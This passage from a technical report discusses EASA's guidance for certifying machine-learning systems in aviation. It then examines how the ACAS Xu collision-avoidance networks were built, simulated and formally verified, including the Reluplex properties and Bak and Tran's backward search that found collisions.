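In EASA's own, more modest example of a formal method, an optimisation tool searches for an adversarial input, and the developers add what it finds to the training data to make the next network more robust. Finding failures this way is valuable but doesn't prove that none remain. A search that finds nothing counts as a proof only if the tool is sound and has covered the entire region.

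Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. They propose a design that they say meets the objectives by construction. Their mathematical point is sound, but Issue 02 does not require correctness on every input. EASA anticipates tests for most of these objectives, even for stability across the whole ODD.

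### Preserving what the developers verified

In slides about an earlier project with the company Daedalean, EASA called it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the network moves from the development computers to the aircraft's. Under IMP-06, EASA therefore asks applicants to list the properties they expect to preserve and then verify that implementation has not degraded them.

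Suppose the aircraft's computer rounds each weight to the nearest 1/128, changing it by up to 1/256. If a unit multiplies 50 inputs between 0 and 1 by their weights and adds the results, the total could be off by up to 50/256, or about 0.2. Random rounding errors mostly cancel, so a typical error would be around 0.01, and the test images might never produce one near the worst case. A formal analysis of the actual weights could calculate the largest error over all permitted inputs.

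EASA supports formal methods most strongly for this objective, writing that specific methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary". It is less strict in its introduction to the same step, where it suggests analysing the implementation, obtaining the same results on the same test set, or using formal methods. An applicant could therefore reasonably ask whether repeating the test would be enough.

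The objective resembles property preservation in DO-333, where a proof about source code must also hold for the object code. Comparing the implemented network with the trained one does not require a definition of the right output, because the trained network is the reference. If the trained network makes mistakes, an implementation proven to match it will make the same ones.

### ForMuLA: formal methods on a bearing-life network

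EASA and Collins Aerospace tried out several of these objectives in ForMuLA, a joint project that reported in April 2023. According to EASA, the test case was a deep learning network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground would use its estimates. The report came out eleven months before the final version of Issue 02, so the team presumably worked from a draft.

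The team used formal methods together with statistical techniques to examine data quality and to verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. For such a network, stability could mean that a little noise in a vibration reading changes the estimate by no more than a few hours. An example of intended behaviour would be that, with everything else equal, stronger signs of wear never lead to a longer estimate:

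if w₂ ≥ w₁, then f(w₂) ≤ f(w₁).

An engineer can write this requirement without knowing the right answer for any particular bearing. This partly makes up for the lack of a specification, since experts often know how outputs should relate to one another even when they cannot say what each one should be. But a network that always answered "1,000 hours" would be perfectly stable and would satisfy the rule about wear. Only data from real bearings or a trustworthy simulation could show that its estimates were useless.

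EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess all three properties for a set of key certification objectives. The project did not recommend particular tools, and it found that the available ones need further development before they can handle large networks with many inputs. The project is good evidence that the methods can work on an industrial network of modest importance to flight safety. However, it was not part of an application for product approval, and a network whose errors could endanger a flight would need far stronger evidence.

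### MLEAP: are the data and the evaluation good enough?

ForMuLA's results fed into a larger European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA launched it in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells formal analysis software for AI. The project studied practical methods for assessing data, generalisation and robustness. *MLEAP final deliverable*, the public report that EASA released in 2024, describes learning assurance as development assurance adapted to components that learn.

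In Issue 02, EASA already draws on the interim findings about data. The researchers found no universal test of data completeness. Developers have to assess each case separately with several methods, which usually takes a lot of expert work and judgement.

One of the methods, principal component analysis, compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that a person can inspect them on a plot. Clusters and empty areas may reveal gaps in the data, but some gaps may not show. For example, if the plot's two axes mostly reflect distance and height, the points could fill it evenly even though the data contain no night landings. Another method counts combinations of features to find imbalances, but it suits only data with few dimensions.

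Entropy measures how complex each example is, for any type of data, and can identify regions so complex that the data probably contain too few examples of them. A fourth method compares examples from different sets, such as the training and test sets, to check that they have similar characteristics. But two sets that both omit snow can be very similar and still represent the ODD badly.

EASA expected the final report to give criteria for when to use each method, and planned to refine its guidance on generalisation and robustness with the project's help. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods meet the objectives. MLEAP's results are useful to a developer preparing an argument, but using one of its methods does not mean EASA will accept the result.

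### AI level and criticality

EASA adjusts its demands to two separate scales. The design assurance level depends on the consequences of a failure, while the AI level depends on the division of work between people and the system. EASA (2026) described four AI levels to a conference of aviation authorities:

| AI level | Role of the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision |
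| 1 | Helps a person take in information or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A network that highlights the runway for the pilot would be at Level 1, while one that steers the aircraft under the pilot's supervision would be at Level 2. A higher level affects the people involved as well as the network. For example, EASA expects stricter measures against loss of skill when a person and a system share a goal than when the system only helps the person with their own goal.

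EASA expects stronger evidence for the network when the component is more critical. It may accept some overlap between test and training data for a component of low criticality, but it expects strict independence at higher criticality. It limits unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to components at design assurance level D, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to establish.

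The latest draft of the concept paper may relax the link between severity and assurance. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that a system with a demonstrable net safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If the proposal survives, an applicant could meet weaker requirements because the system prevents other kinds of accidents. The applicant would need convincing evidence of that benefit, which might be as hard to obtain as the evidence it replaces.

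### From concept paper to regulation

None of these texts is law. EASA writes that Issue 02 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply it to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which has a similar role to the FAA's issue paper. EASA reports elsewhere that it was already using its first concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

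EASA opened rulemaking task RMT.0742 to turn the guidance into general rules. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the basis. The work begins with a general framework for aviation that responds to the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. EASA will then write means of compliance and guidance that apply across aviation, and adapt the rules for individual domains such as aircraft design, air operations and air traffic management.

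The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. In it, EASA proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An NPA is a draft for public comment and does not bind applicants. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will cover the individual domains.

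EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and describes it as the final concept paper under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August, and the text remains a proposal.

Proposed Issue 03 also changes how applicants deal with generalisation. Comparing the two issues, Christensen and colleagues match LM-04 to two new objectives, one to meet before training and one after. This division is practical because developers can set a target and estimate how much data they need before training, but can calculate a useful bound for a large network only once they have a trained network to test. The rulemaking task is still based on Issue 02, so applicants preparing evidence now cannot be sure which version of the objective the final rules will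 contain.

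## How were the ACAS Xu networks built, and what did simulation show?

Engineers trained the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to reproduce a table of scores that was too large for an aircraft's computer. This makes them surrogate models in EASA's sense. Unlike a network that recognizes runways, they have something close to a specification, because the table lists the intended output for 120 million situations.

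### One advisory a second

Large airliners carry TCAS, which tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. ACAS X is a newer family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned ones. NASA flew ACAS Xu on its Ikhana drone in 2014.

ACAS Xu can issue horizontal and vertical advisories, but the networks cover only the horizontal ones. Once a second, they select one of five advisories: weak left or weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees a second), strong left or strong right (3 degrees a second), or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The advisories are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

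Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder). The last column gives an invented example.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 20,000 ft |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | 0° (straight ahead) |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | 180° (opposite) |
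| v_own | Ownship's speed | 500 ft/s |
| v_int | Intruder's speed | 500 ft/s |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 s (same altitude) |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | Clear of conflict |

These two aircraft will meet in 20 seconds. A strong turn that starts now would move the ownship about 4,800 ft sideways by then. The same turn started with five seconds left would move it only about 325 ft, and the encounter would end in an NMAC.

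### Scores from a Markov decision process

Turning early is safer, but a system that turns for every distant aircraft would be useless. The designers balanced the two with a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine how probable each next state is. They assign a large penalty to an NMAC and small ones to disruptive advisories. The score *Q* of action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward *R* plus the average score of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later step:

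Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum covers every possible next state *s*′ and the maximum covers every action *a*′ available there.

Suppose an NMAC scores −1,000 and a turn scores −1. At the last chance to act, doing nothing leads to an NMAC half the time, for an average score of −500. Turning leads to one 20% of the time, for an average of −201, so turning is better. One step earlier, doing nothing has a 10% chance of leading to that last-chance state, so it scores 0.1 × −201, or about −20. Turning has a 0.5% chance and scores about −2, including the −1 for the turn, so the system should turn. If doing nothing had only a 0.2% chance, it would score about −0.4 and be the better choice.

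This method of working backwards through every state is called dynamic programming. Engineers do it on the ground, so the aircraft only has to look up the five scores for its current state and choose the best.

The sensors never measure the state exactly, so the system considers several possible states and weights each state's scores by its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the intruder is in a harmless position, where "clear of conflict" scores −1 and a weak left turn scores −3. In the other possible position, they score −20 and −4. The weighted totals are −6.7 and −3.3, so the system advises the turn, although turning is the worse choice in the likelier position. A compressed version of the table must therefore approximate the scores as well as preserve which advisory is best in each state.

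### A table too large for the aircraft

The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The designers reduced this by a factor of 180, to 2.4 gigabytes, by dropping states where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining table has 120 million states, each with five four-byte scores.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimated that older avionics would need a version of the table smaller than about 120 megabytes. Newer hardware could hold the whole table, but certifying that hardware is slow and expensive. Memory is still an obstacle. Christensen and colleagues say embedding the table requires at least 4 gigabytes, while recent flight management computers offer 512 megabytes.

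Conventional compression did not solve the problem. One method shrinks the table by using its symmetries, since a left turn in one encounter corresponds to a right turn in its mirror image. The most faithful version took 813 megabytes. The smallest took 173 megabytes and changed the best advisory in almost 12% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes changed the best advisory in more than 6% of states.

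### Training a network to copy the table

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with a single network of six hidden layers. The network stores about 600,000 numbers instead of 600 million and takes up 2.4 megabytes.

Training needs a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual choice, mean squared error, penalizes a score that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a score of −1.0 and a weak left turn −1.2. A network that outputs −1.15 and −1.05 is off by 0.15 on each score and changes which advisory is best. Outputs of −0.85 and −1.35 are also off by 0.15 each, but the best advisory stays the same.

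The team therefore used an asymmetric loss function, which adds a penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other's, because these errors can change which advisory the network chooses. The extra penalty is four times as large for the best advisory, since there are four others. Where the table called for a turn, the network chose the same advisory 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% under mean squared error.

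The networks' best advisory still differed from the listed one in about 2% of all states, or some 2.4 million. The team measured this on the training states, which would be a serious mistake for a runway detector but is acceptable here because the aim is to memorize a complete list. However, the comparison covers only the listed states, and a real encounter almost always falls between them.

### From one network to 45

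The single network was about 50 times slower than a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders nearby, the system may need hundreds of evaluations within one second, on a computer much slower than a modern one. The 2018 design therefore uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. Only one network has to run for each state, which makes the design about 3% faster than the table.

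Julian and colleagues describe six layers of 45 units in each small network. The public versions, analysed in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) and by later researchers, have six layers of 50 units. Each public network contains 13,305 weights and constants, so the 45 networks together still hold about 600,000 numbers.

The first set of small networks performed worse than the table, and the team traced this to two causes. One was a penalty for "clear of conflict" that applies when the system has already advised a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if they flew straight. This penalty makes the score drop by 15 or more at the edge of a region, but a network's output can only change continuously. The team removed the penalty from the training data and used a conventional formula to add it to the network's output, so that part of the behaviour again comes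 from code that an engineer can trace to a requirement.

The other cause was that the asymmetric loss function had unintentionally widened the gap between the best score and the rest. Designers tune the system by adjusting the scores during operation, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early, but with the wider gap these adjustments often failed to change which advisory was chosen. The team retrained the networks to favour the advisory that is best after the adjustments.

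### Results of the simulated encounters

The researchers compared the table with its replacements by running each in a simulator. A statistical model of air traffic generated the encounters, with varied geometries and sensor noise. In the 2016 set, which concentrates on near misses, each encounter is weighted by how probable it is in real traffic, much as in importance sampling.

The often quoted figure of 1.5 million encounters comes from the test of the single large network. A later test of the small networks used 10 million encounters and an updated table that was less likely to interrupt a turn too early.

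| Encounters | System | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Chance of an alert | Chance of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Original table | 1.546 | 55% | 0.74% |
| 1.5 million | Single large network | 1.272 | 53% | 0.69% |
| 10 million | Updated table | 1.472 | 67% | 2.70% |
| 10 million | First 45 networks | 1.846 | 57% | 4.75% |
| 10 million | 45 networks, penalty removed from training | 1.564 | 61% | 4.35% |
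| 10 million | Final 45 networks | 1.451 | 65% | 3.14% |

The risk of an NMAC was therefore a little over one in ten thousand encounters, and the single network reduced it by about 18% compared with the table. If all encounters counted equally, the table would have had about 232 NMACs and the network about 191. Two independent samples of this size would typically differ by about 20 by chance, so the gap of 41 suggests a real improvement but isn't conclusive. The final small networks would have had 1,451 NMACs and the table 1,472, a difference that chance could easily explain. The first set would have had 1,846, which is clearly worse than the table. These checks are rough because the encounters have different weights and the systems may have faced the same ones.

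A plausible reason the network was safer than the table it copied is that the network's scores change smoothly between states, whereas the table uses the scores of the nearest entry. In one simulated encounter, the network advised a turn seven seconds before the table did and avoided an NMAC. A table with better interpolation might have done equally well. Some departures from the table improved safety, so matching the table and avoiding collisions are separate requirements.

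If an aircraft had one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, a risk of 1.45 in 10,000 would mean about one NMAC in seven million hours. That figure also depends on how well the model represents the traffic where the aircraft flies. Julian and colleagues wanted a broader set of encounters before concluding that the network alerts less often than the table.

An average can also hide a rare fault. Suppose the network steered the aircraft into a collision in one encounter per million. This would add only 0.01 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, and the fault would have a 22% chance of never appearing in 1.5 million encounters. *Reluplex* therefore treats the simulations as insufficient to prove that faulty behaviour is absent.

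### What the risk ratio leaves out

Engineers often judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = NMACs with the system / NMACs without it.

A ratio below 1 means the system prevents more NMACs than it causes. Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 1,000 NMACs without the system. With it, 150 of these still occur, and 20 new ones occur in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The risk ratio is 170/1,000, or 0.17, so the system removes 83% of the risk. A second system that fails to prevent 169 NMACs and causes only one would have the same ratio.

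To separate the two kinds, engineers have to simulate every encounter twice, with the system on and off, and compare each pair of outcomes. The distinction matters because an authority may more readily tolerate a system that cannot prevent every collision than one that turns a safe aircraft into another's path. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that the measure does not make this distinction, and formal verification later found a case in which the networks caused such a turn.

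The published tests compare the networks with the table, but they do not include a run without collision avoidance. Nobody can therefore use them to calculate a risk ratio, which would measure how much the networks or the table reduce the risk.

### The prototype and the standard

The networks were an early research prototype, and their designers acknowledged from the start that certification was a significant concern. The standard for ACAS Xu is table-based. RTCA (2020), the American body that also publishes DO-178C, issued it as DO-386 on 17 December 2020, and the European edition is ED-275. The second volume of DO-386 describes the algorithms that track other aircraft and choose advisories.

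The prototype also covers less than the standard. It issues no vertical advisories, and it starts to respond when the intruder is within 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles). According to Christensen and colleagues, DO-386 requires surveillance out to 14 nautical miles for head-on encounters. An intruder closing at 1,000 ft per second would cover those 4 nautical miles in about 24 seconds, which is longer than the encounter in the first example.

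The ACAS Xu prototype became one of the most widely used test cases for neural network verification. Its networks are public and small, and engineers can state simply how they should behave in many situations. For example, they should never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. But a fault that verifiers find in these networks may not be present in the ACAS Xu standard's tables.

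## What did formal verification find in the ACAS Xu networks?

Researchers have checked the prototype's 45 networks against two kinds of property. An open-loop property, such as the rule about an intruder close ahead, concerns a network's output for one input and involves no model of how the aircraft then move. A closed-loop property, such as "no NMAC occurs", covers the network and the moving aircraft together over time. Most of the work has been on open-loop properties, which are easier to check. The best-known set of these comes from *Reluplex*, which also introduced a verification tool of the same name.

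### Splitting ReLU units into cases

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, an engineer can run the network on that input and see the violation.

For any one pattern of active and inactive ReLU units, the network is a linear formula. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can then quickly find a violating input or show that there is none. But a network with 300 units has far too many patterns to try one by one. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

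A tiny network shows how splitting works. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. An engineer can prove that the output never exceeds 1 by splitting on whether the first unit is active. If it is active, *x* is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is *x*, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, *x* is at most 0 and the sum is −*x*, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations of states, but two cases were enough because fixing the first unit's state also determined how the second behaved.

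Reluplex splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. It starts with trial values that may violate some constraints, including the one that ties a unit's output to its input, and repairs these violations one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits that unit. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and the team often found that splitting about 10% of the units fixed the state of all the others.

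General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. The team gave Reluplex and five of them eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the others answered three.

### Ten properties and their results

The team then checked ten properties that describe how the networks should behave. In the public networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory, which is the reverse of the convention in the Markov decision process.

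| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | Held on all |
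| 4 | The same, if the intruder is flying away more slowly than the ownship | 42 | Held on all |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
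| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Held |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict", even after a strong left turn | 1 | Held |

Of the 171 checks, 130 proved that the property held, 36 found a violation and five ran out of time. Checking property 6 took about 50 hours for a single network.

Properties 3 and 4 exclude the three networks used when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least about a minute. A likely reason is that "clear of conflict" can be a sensible advisory in those conditions, even with an intruder directly ahead.

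The team judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their last advisory, so after a turn they may advise another even if the intruder is far away. This explains why "clear of conflict" might not be the best advisory. But property 2 fails only if "clear of conflict" is the worst of the five, and a bias towards repeating "weak left" does not obviously put "strong right" ahead of it too. The team may well have been right that the behaviour was harmless, but they decided this after seeing the result. In a certification project, they would have had to correct the requirement and justify the change.

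Reluplex showed that property 8 failed by finding an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The team treated this as a real fault and planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so the formal search confirmed a known problem and supplied an exact example of it.

The timeouts were probably due more to the limits of 2017 tools than to any fault in the networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Reluplex's successor, Marabou, could handle all its ACAS Xu benchmarks within an hour each on four processor cores. Researchers still use the ten properties to compare tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) turns them into 186 checks, because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. It allows 116 seconds per check.

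Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which would concern a certification authority because rounding errors can accumulate over a search that may involve millions of steps. The tool measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and corrects it if necessary, but the *Reluplex* paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee soundness. This doubt does not apply to the violations, because anyone can confirm them by running the network. The 130 proofs are strong evidence, but an applicant under DO-333 would also have to justify that the method is sound.

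### Robustness and probability

The team also tested whether small input changes could alter the advisory at five input points in one network. They let every input vary by up to a set limit, and repeated the test with limits from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, Reluplex proved that the advisory stayed the same for every limit tested. At the other two, it proved this for limits up to 0.025 and found a change at 0.05. These proofs are of the local kind that EASA mentions in its guidance on robustness, and they cover only five small regions of one network's input space. To prove robustness everywhere, a tool has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and the team managed this only on small networks.

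*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that the networks violate property 2, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. These bounds could be more useful than a bare failure, since a very rare violation may matter less than a frequent one. However, the paper counts an output as unsafe if "clear of conflict" is the best advisory, whereas the original property only requires that it not be the worst. "Clear of conflict" is usually the right advisory when a slow intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. If the paper's description matches the experiment, the bounds concern a different and rather odd requirement, which is a kind of mistake that a verifier cannot detect.

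### Why passing all ten would not be enough

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties "sanity checks". Both men had helped design the networks and had co-written *Reluplex*. A network that passes a sanity check may still allow a collision, though a failure deserves attention.

Property 3, for example, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, the ownship is flying at 980 ft per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 ft per second or faster, and will be within 500 ft of each other in at most 0.7 seconds. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 ft sideways in that time. All 42 networks correctly advise a turn, but if the two aircraft are at the same altitude, an NMAC is already unavoidable.

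An open-loop property also covers only one decision. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy property 3 each time, since it never reports "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly almost straight. Finding out whether a collision can happen requires tracking the advisories and the aircraft's movements together, second by second.

### Searching backwards from a collision

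Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues evaluated the networks in closed loop in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. The usual closed-loop method works forwards from a set of starting states, calculating every state that could follow. Bak and Tran, who also worked on that study, report that such analyses of the ACAS Xu networks had covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. The full range of starting states includes every direction, heading and speed, and a forward analysis spends most of its computation on encounters that never become dangerous.

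In 2022 the two researchers tried to cover the whole range by starting from the collisions. Their assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once. It flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". Real conditions would be much harder, so a collision under these assumptions is a serious failure.

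The researchers began by listing every possible collision. Only relative position matters, so they could always place the intruder at the same point, flying due east. The ownship could be anywhere within 500 ft of it, with any heading and any permitted speed. They divided these states into boxes 500 ft wide, with steps of 100 ft per second for each aircraft's speed and 1.5 degrees for the heading. They also distinguished five possible previous advisories and two vertical situations, one in which the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout and one in which they lost vertical separation at the moment of collision. This gave 1,267,200 boxes.

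They also changed the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and running it on each one shows what it advises. This avoids the case splitting that Reluplex needs and works for a network of any size or type. The rounding affects only the network's input, and the aircraft still move continuously.

For each box, the algorithm calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. If the ownship turns at a fixed rate, one second of flight multiplies the positions and velocities by a fixed matrix, so the inverse matrix gives the earlier states exactly. The collision can happen only if the network advised that turn in one of those earlier states, so the algorithm runs the network on every rounded state in the set and discards those where the network gives a different advisory. It does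 this for all five networks that could have been in use, one for each possible previous advisory.

If no states remain, that collision cannot be reached and the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm goes back another second and repeats the process. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found a complete path from a valid starting state to a collision, because the system responds only within that distance.

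Such a path might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore took a point from the middle of each set of starting states and replayed the encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft collided again, the failure was real. Otherwise, the algorithm halved one of the grid's step sizes and tried again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

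On a server with 128 virtual processors, they usually had a real collision in less than a minute.

### Four ways to collide

In one case, the ownship flies at 140 ft per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow ownship cannot get far enough away, and the aircraft come within 309 ft of each other. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, they would have passed about 490 ft apart if neither had turned, which is also an NMAC, so the system did not cause this one, though it failed to prevent it. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

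The second case is more worrying because the system turned a safe encounter into a collision, a possibility that a risk ratio can hide. The intruder starts 61,462 ft away, almost directly behind the ownship, flying at 1,100 ft per second against the ownship's 114. By the same calculation, the aircraft would pass about 4,260 ft apart if both flew straight on. For seven seconds the system reports "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still 54,540 ft away, it advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for the next 54 seconds, and the ownship turns almost 90 degrees, back towards the intruder's path. The two aircraft come within 254 ft of each other.

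Another collision seems to result from how the designers represent angles. The direction to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". The ownship is flying at 111 ft per second and the intruder at 390, and they would pass about 75 ft apart if neither turned. The system advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds. The intruder's direction then changes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, a numerical jump of almost 359 for a real change of little more than one degree. The advisory immediately switches from "weak left" to "strong right", and the aircraft come within 471 ft of each other 16 seconds later.

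Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. They did not test this, for example by retraining the network with an input that has no jump, but the timing makes it plausible. The direction becomes negative again one second later while the right turn continues, which would fit the bias towards repeating the last advisory. The ten properties would probably not reveal such a fault, because an engineer would have to suspect it before writing a property about it.

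In the last example, two fast aircraft, flying at 964 and 1,198 ft per second, lose vertical separation after 75 seconds, when they are 498.5 ft apart. This counts as an NMAC by only 1.5 ft, so it is weaker evidence of danger than the tail chase. However, Bak and Tran think the aircraft could have avoided it if the system had not kept advising a right turn in the final seconds.

### A proof for fast aircraft

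Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next asked whether the system would be safe if the ownship was fast enough. They restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second, left the intruder's speed unrestricted, and halved the grid's steps for position and speed. The algorithm checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. When they tried ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft per second, it found the 964 ft per second case.

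The proof applies only to the rounded system. Bak and Tran state that the original could still be unsafe, since its networks receive exact values and may give a different advisory between two grid points. If the aircraft also rounded the values before passing them to the networks, the proof would apply to the system that flies, which would behave like a very large lookup table. Bak and Tran think certification might favour such a design, although its advisories would be slightly worse.

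The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft per second could cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone between two checks. A slightly earlier or later start would often put them inside it at a check, so the gap is probably small. Bak and Tran say known techniques could close it.

Finally, the range of speeds is of limited practical use, because 1,000 ft per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises and much faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. The failures occur at speeds these aircraft are more likely to fly.

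### Could simulation have found the collisions?

Bak and Tran also tested how well simulation would have done under the same favourable assumptions. For each of the two vertical situations, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole operating range and no sensor noise.

| | Same altitude throughout | Vertical separation running out |
|---|---|---|
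| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed reported from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

With the aircraft at the same altitude, about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision, so a single batch would almost certainly contain some. In the other situation, collisions are much rarer because the aircraft have to be close together at the very second when vertical separation runs out. If the runs are independent, the chance that a batch contains no collision is

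P(none) = e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93.

An engineer who ran one batch would therefore have a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. The engineer would need about ten batches, or 15 million runs, to have even a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

Simulation also missed collisions at the more extreme speeds. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 ft per second, but the backward search found the one at 390 ft per second. Random sampling tends to find the largest groups of failures, whereas the backward search can follow a path even if very few starting states lead to it.

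In the paper's simulated collisions at the same altitude, the intruder averaged 998 ft per second and the ownship 133. The paper describes these collisions as mostly involving a slow intruder and a fast ownship, but the individual examples agree with the averages, so "slow" and "fast" must have been swapped.

The designers' first simulation campaign did record collisions, but they had designed it to measure average risk in realistic traffic, with sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft. Bak and Tran point out that such a result doesn't show whether a given collision came from the noise or from the system itself. Simulations without noise would have revealed some of these faults, but finding the rarest ones, or proving that a range of conditions contains none, required the backward search.

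### Proofs for simpler systems

Three years earlier, Julian and Kochenderfer had produced a closed-loop proof without rounding the network's inputs, but for a simpler system. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, they built two open-source imitations: HorizontalCAS, which issues turn advisories, and VerticalCAS, which issues climb or descend advisories.

HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with 125 units instead of 300. The ownship always flies at 200 ft per second and the intruder at 185. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million small cells and used the verification tool Reluval to determine which advisories each network could give anywhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

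They then worked forwards from every possible starting cell. At each step they marked every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell could occur anywhere in it. This overestimates what the aircraft can reach, so if no marked cell contains an NMAC, the real system cannot reach one either. Eventually the set of marked cells stopped changing, so the result held for all future time. The analysis guaranteed a separation of at least 1,046 ft, more than twice the limit.

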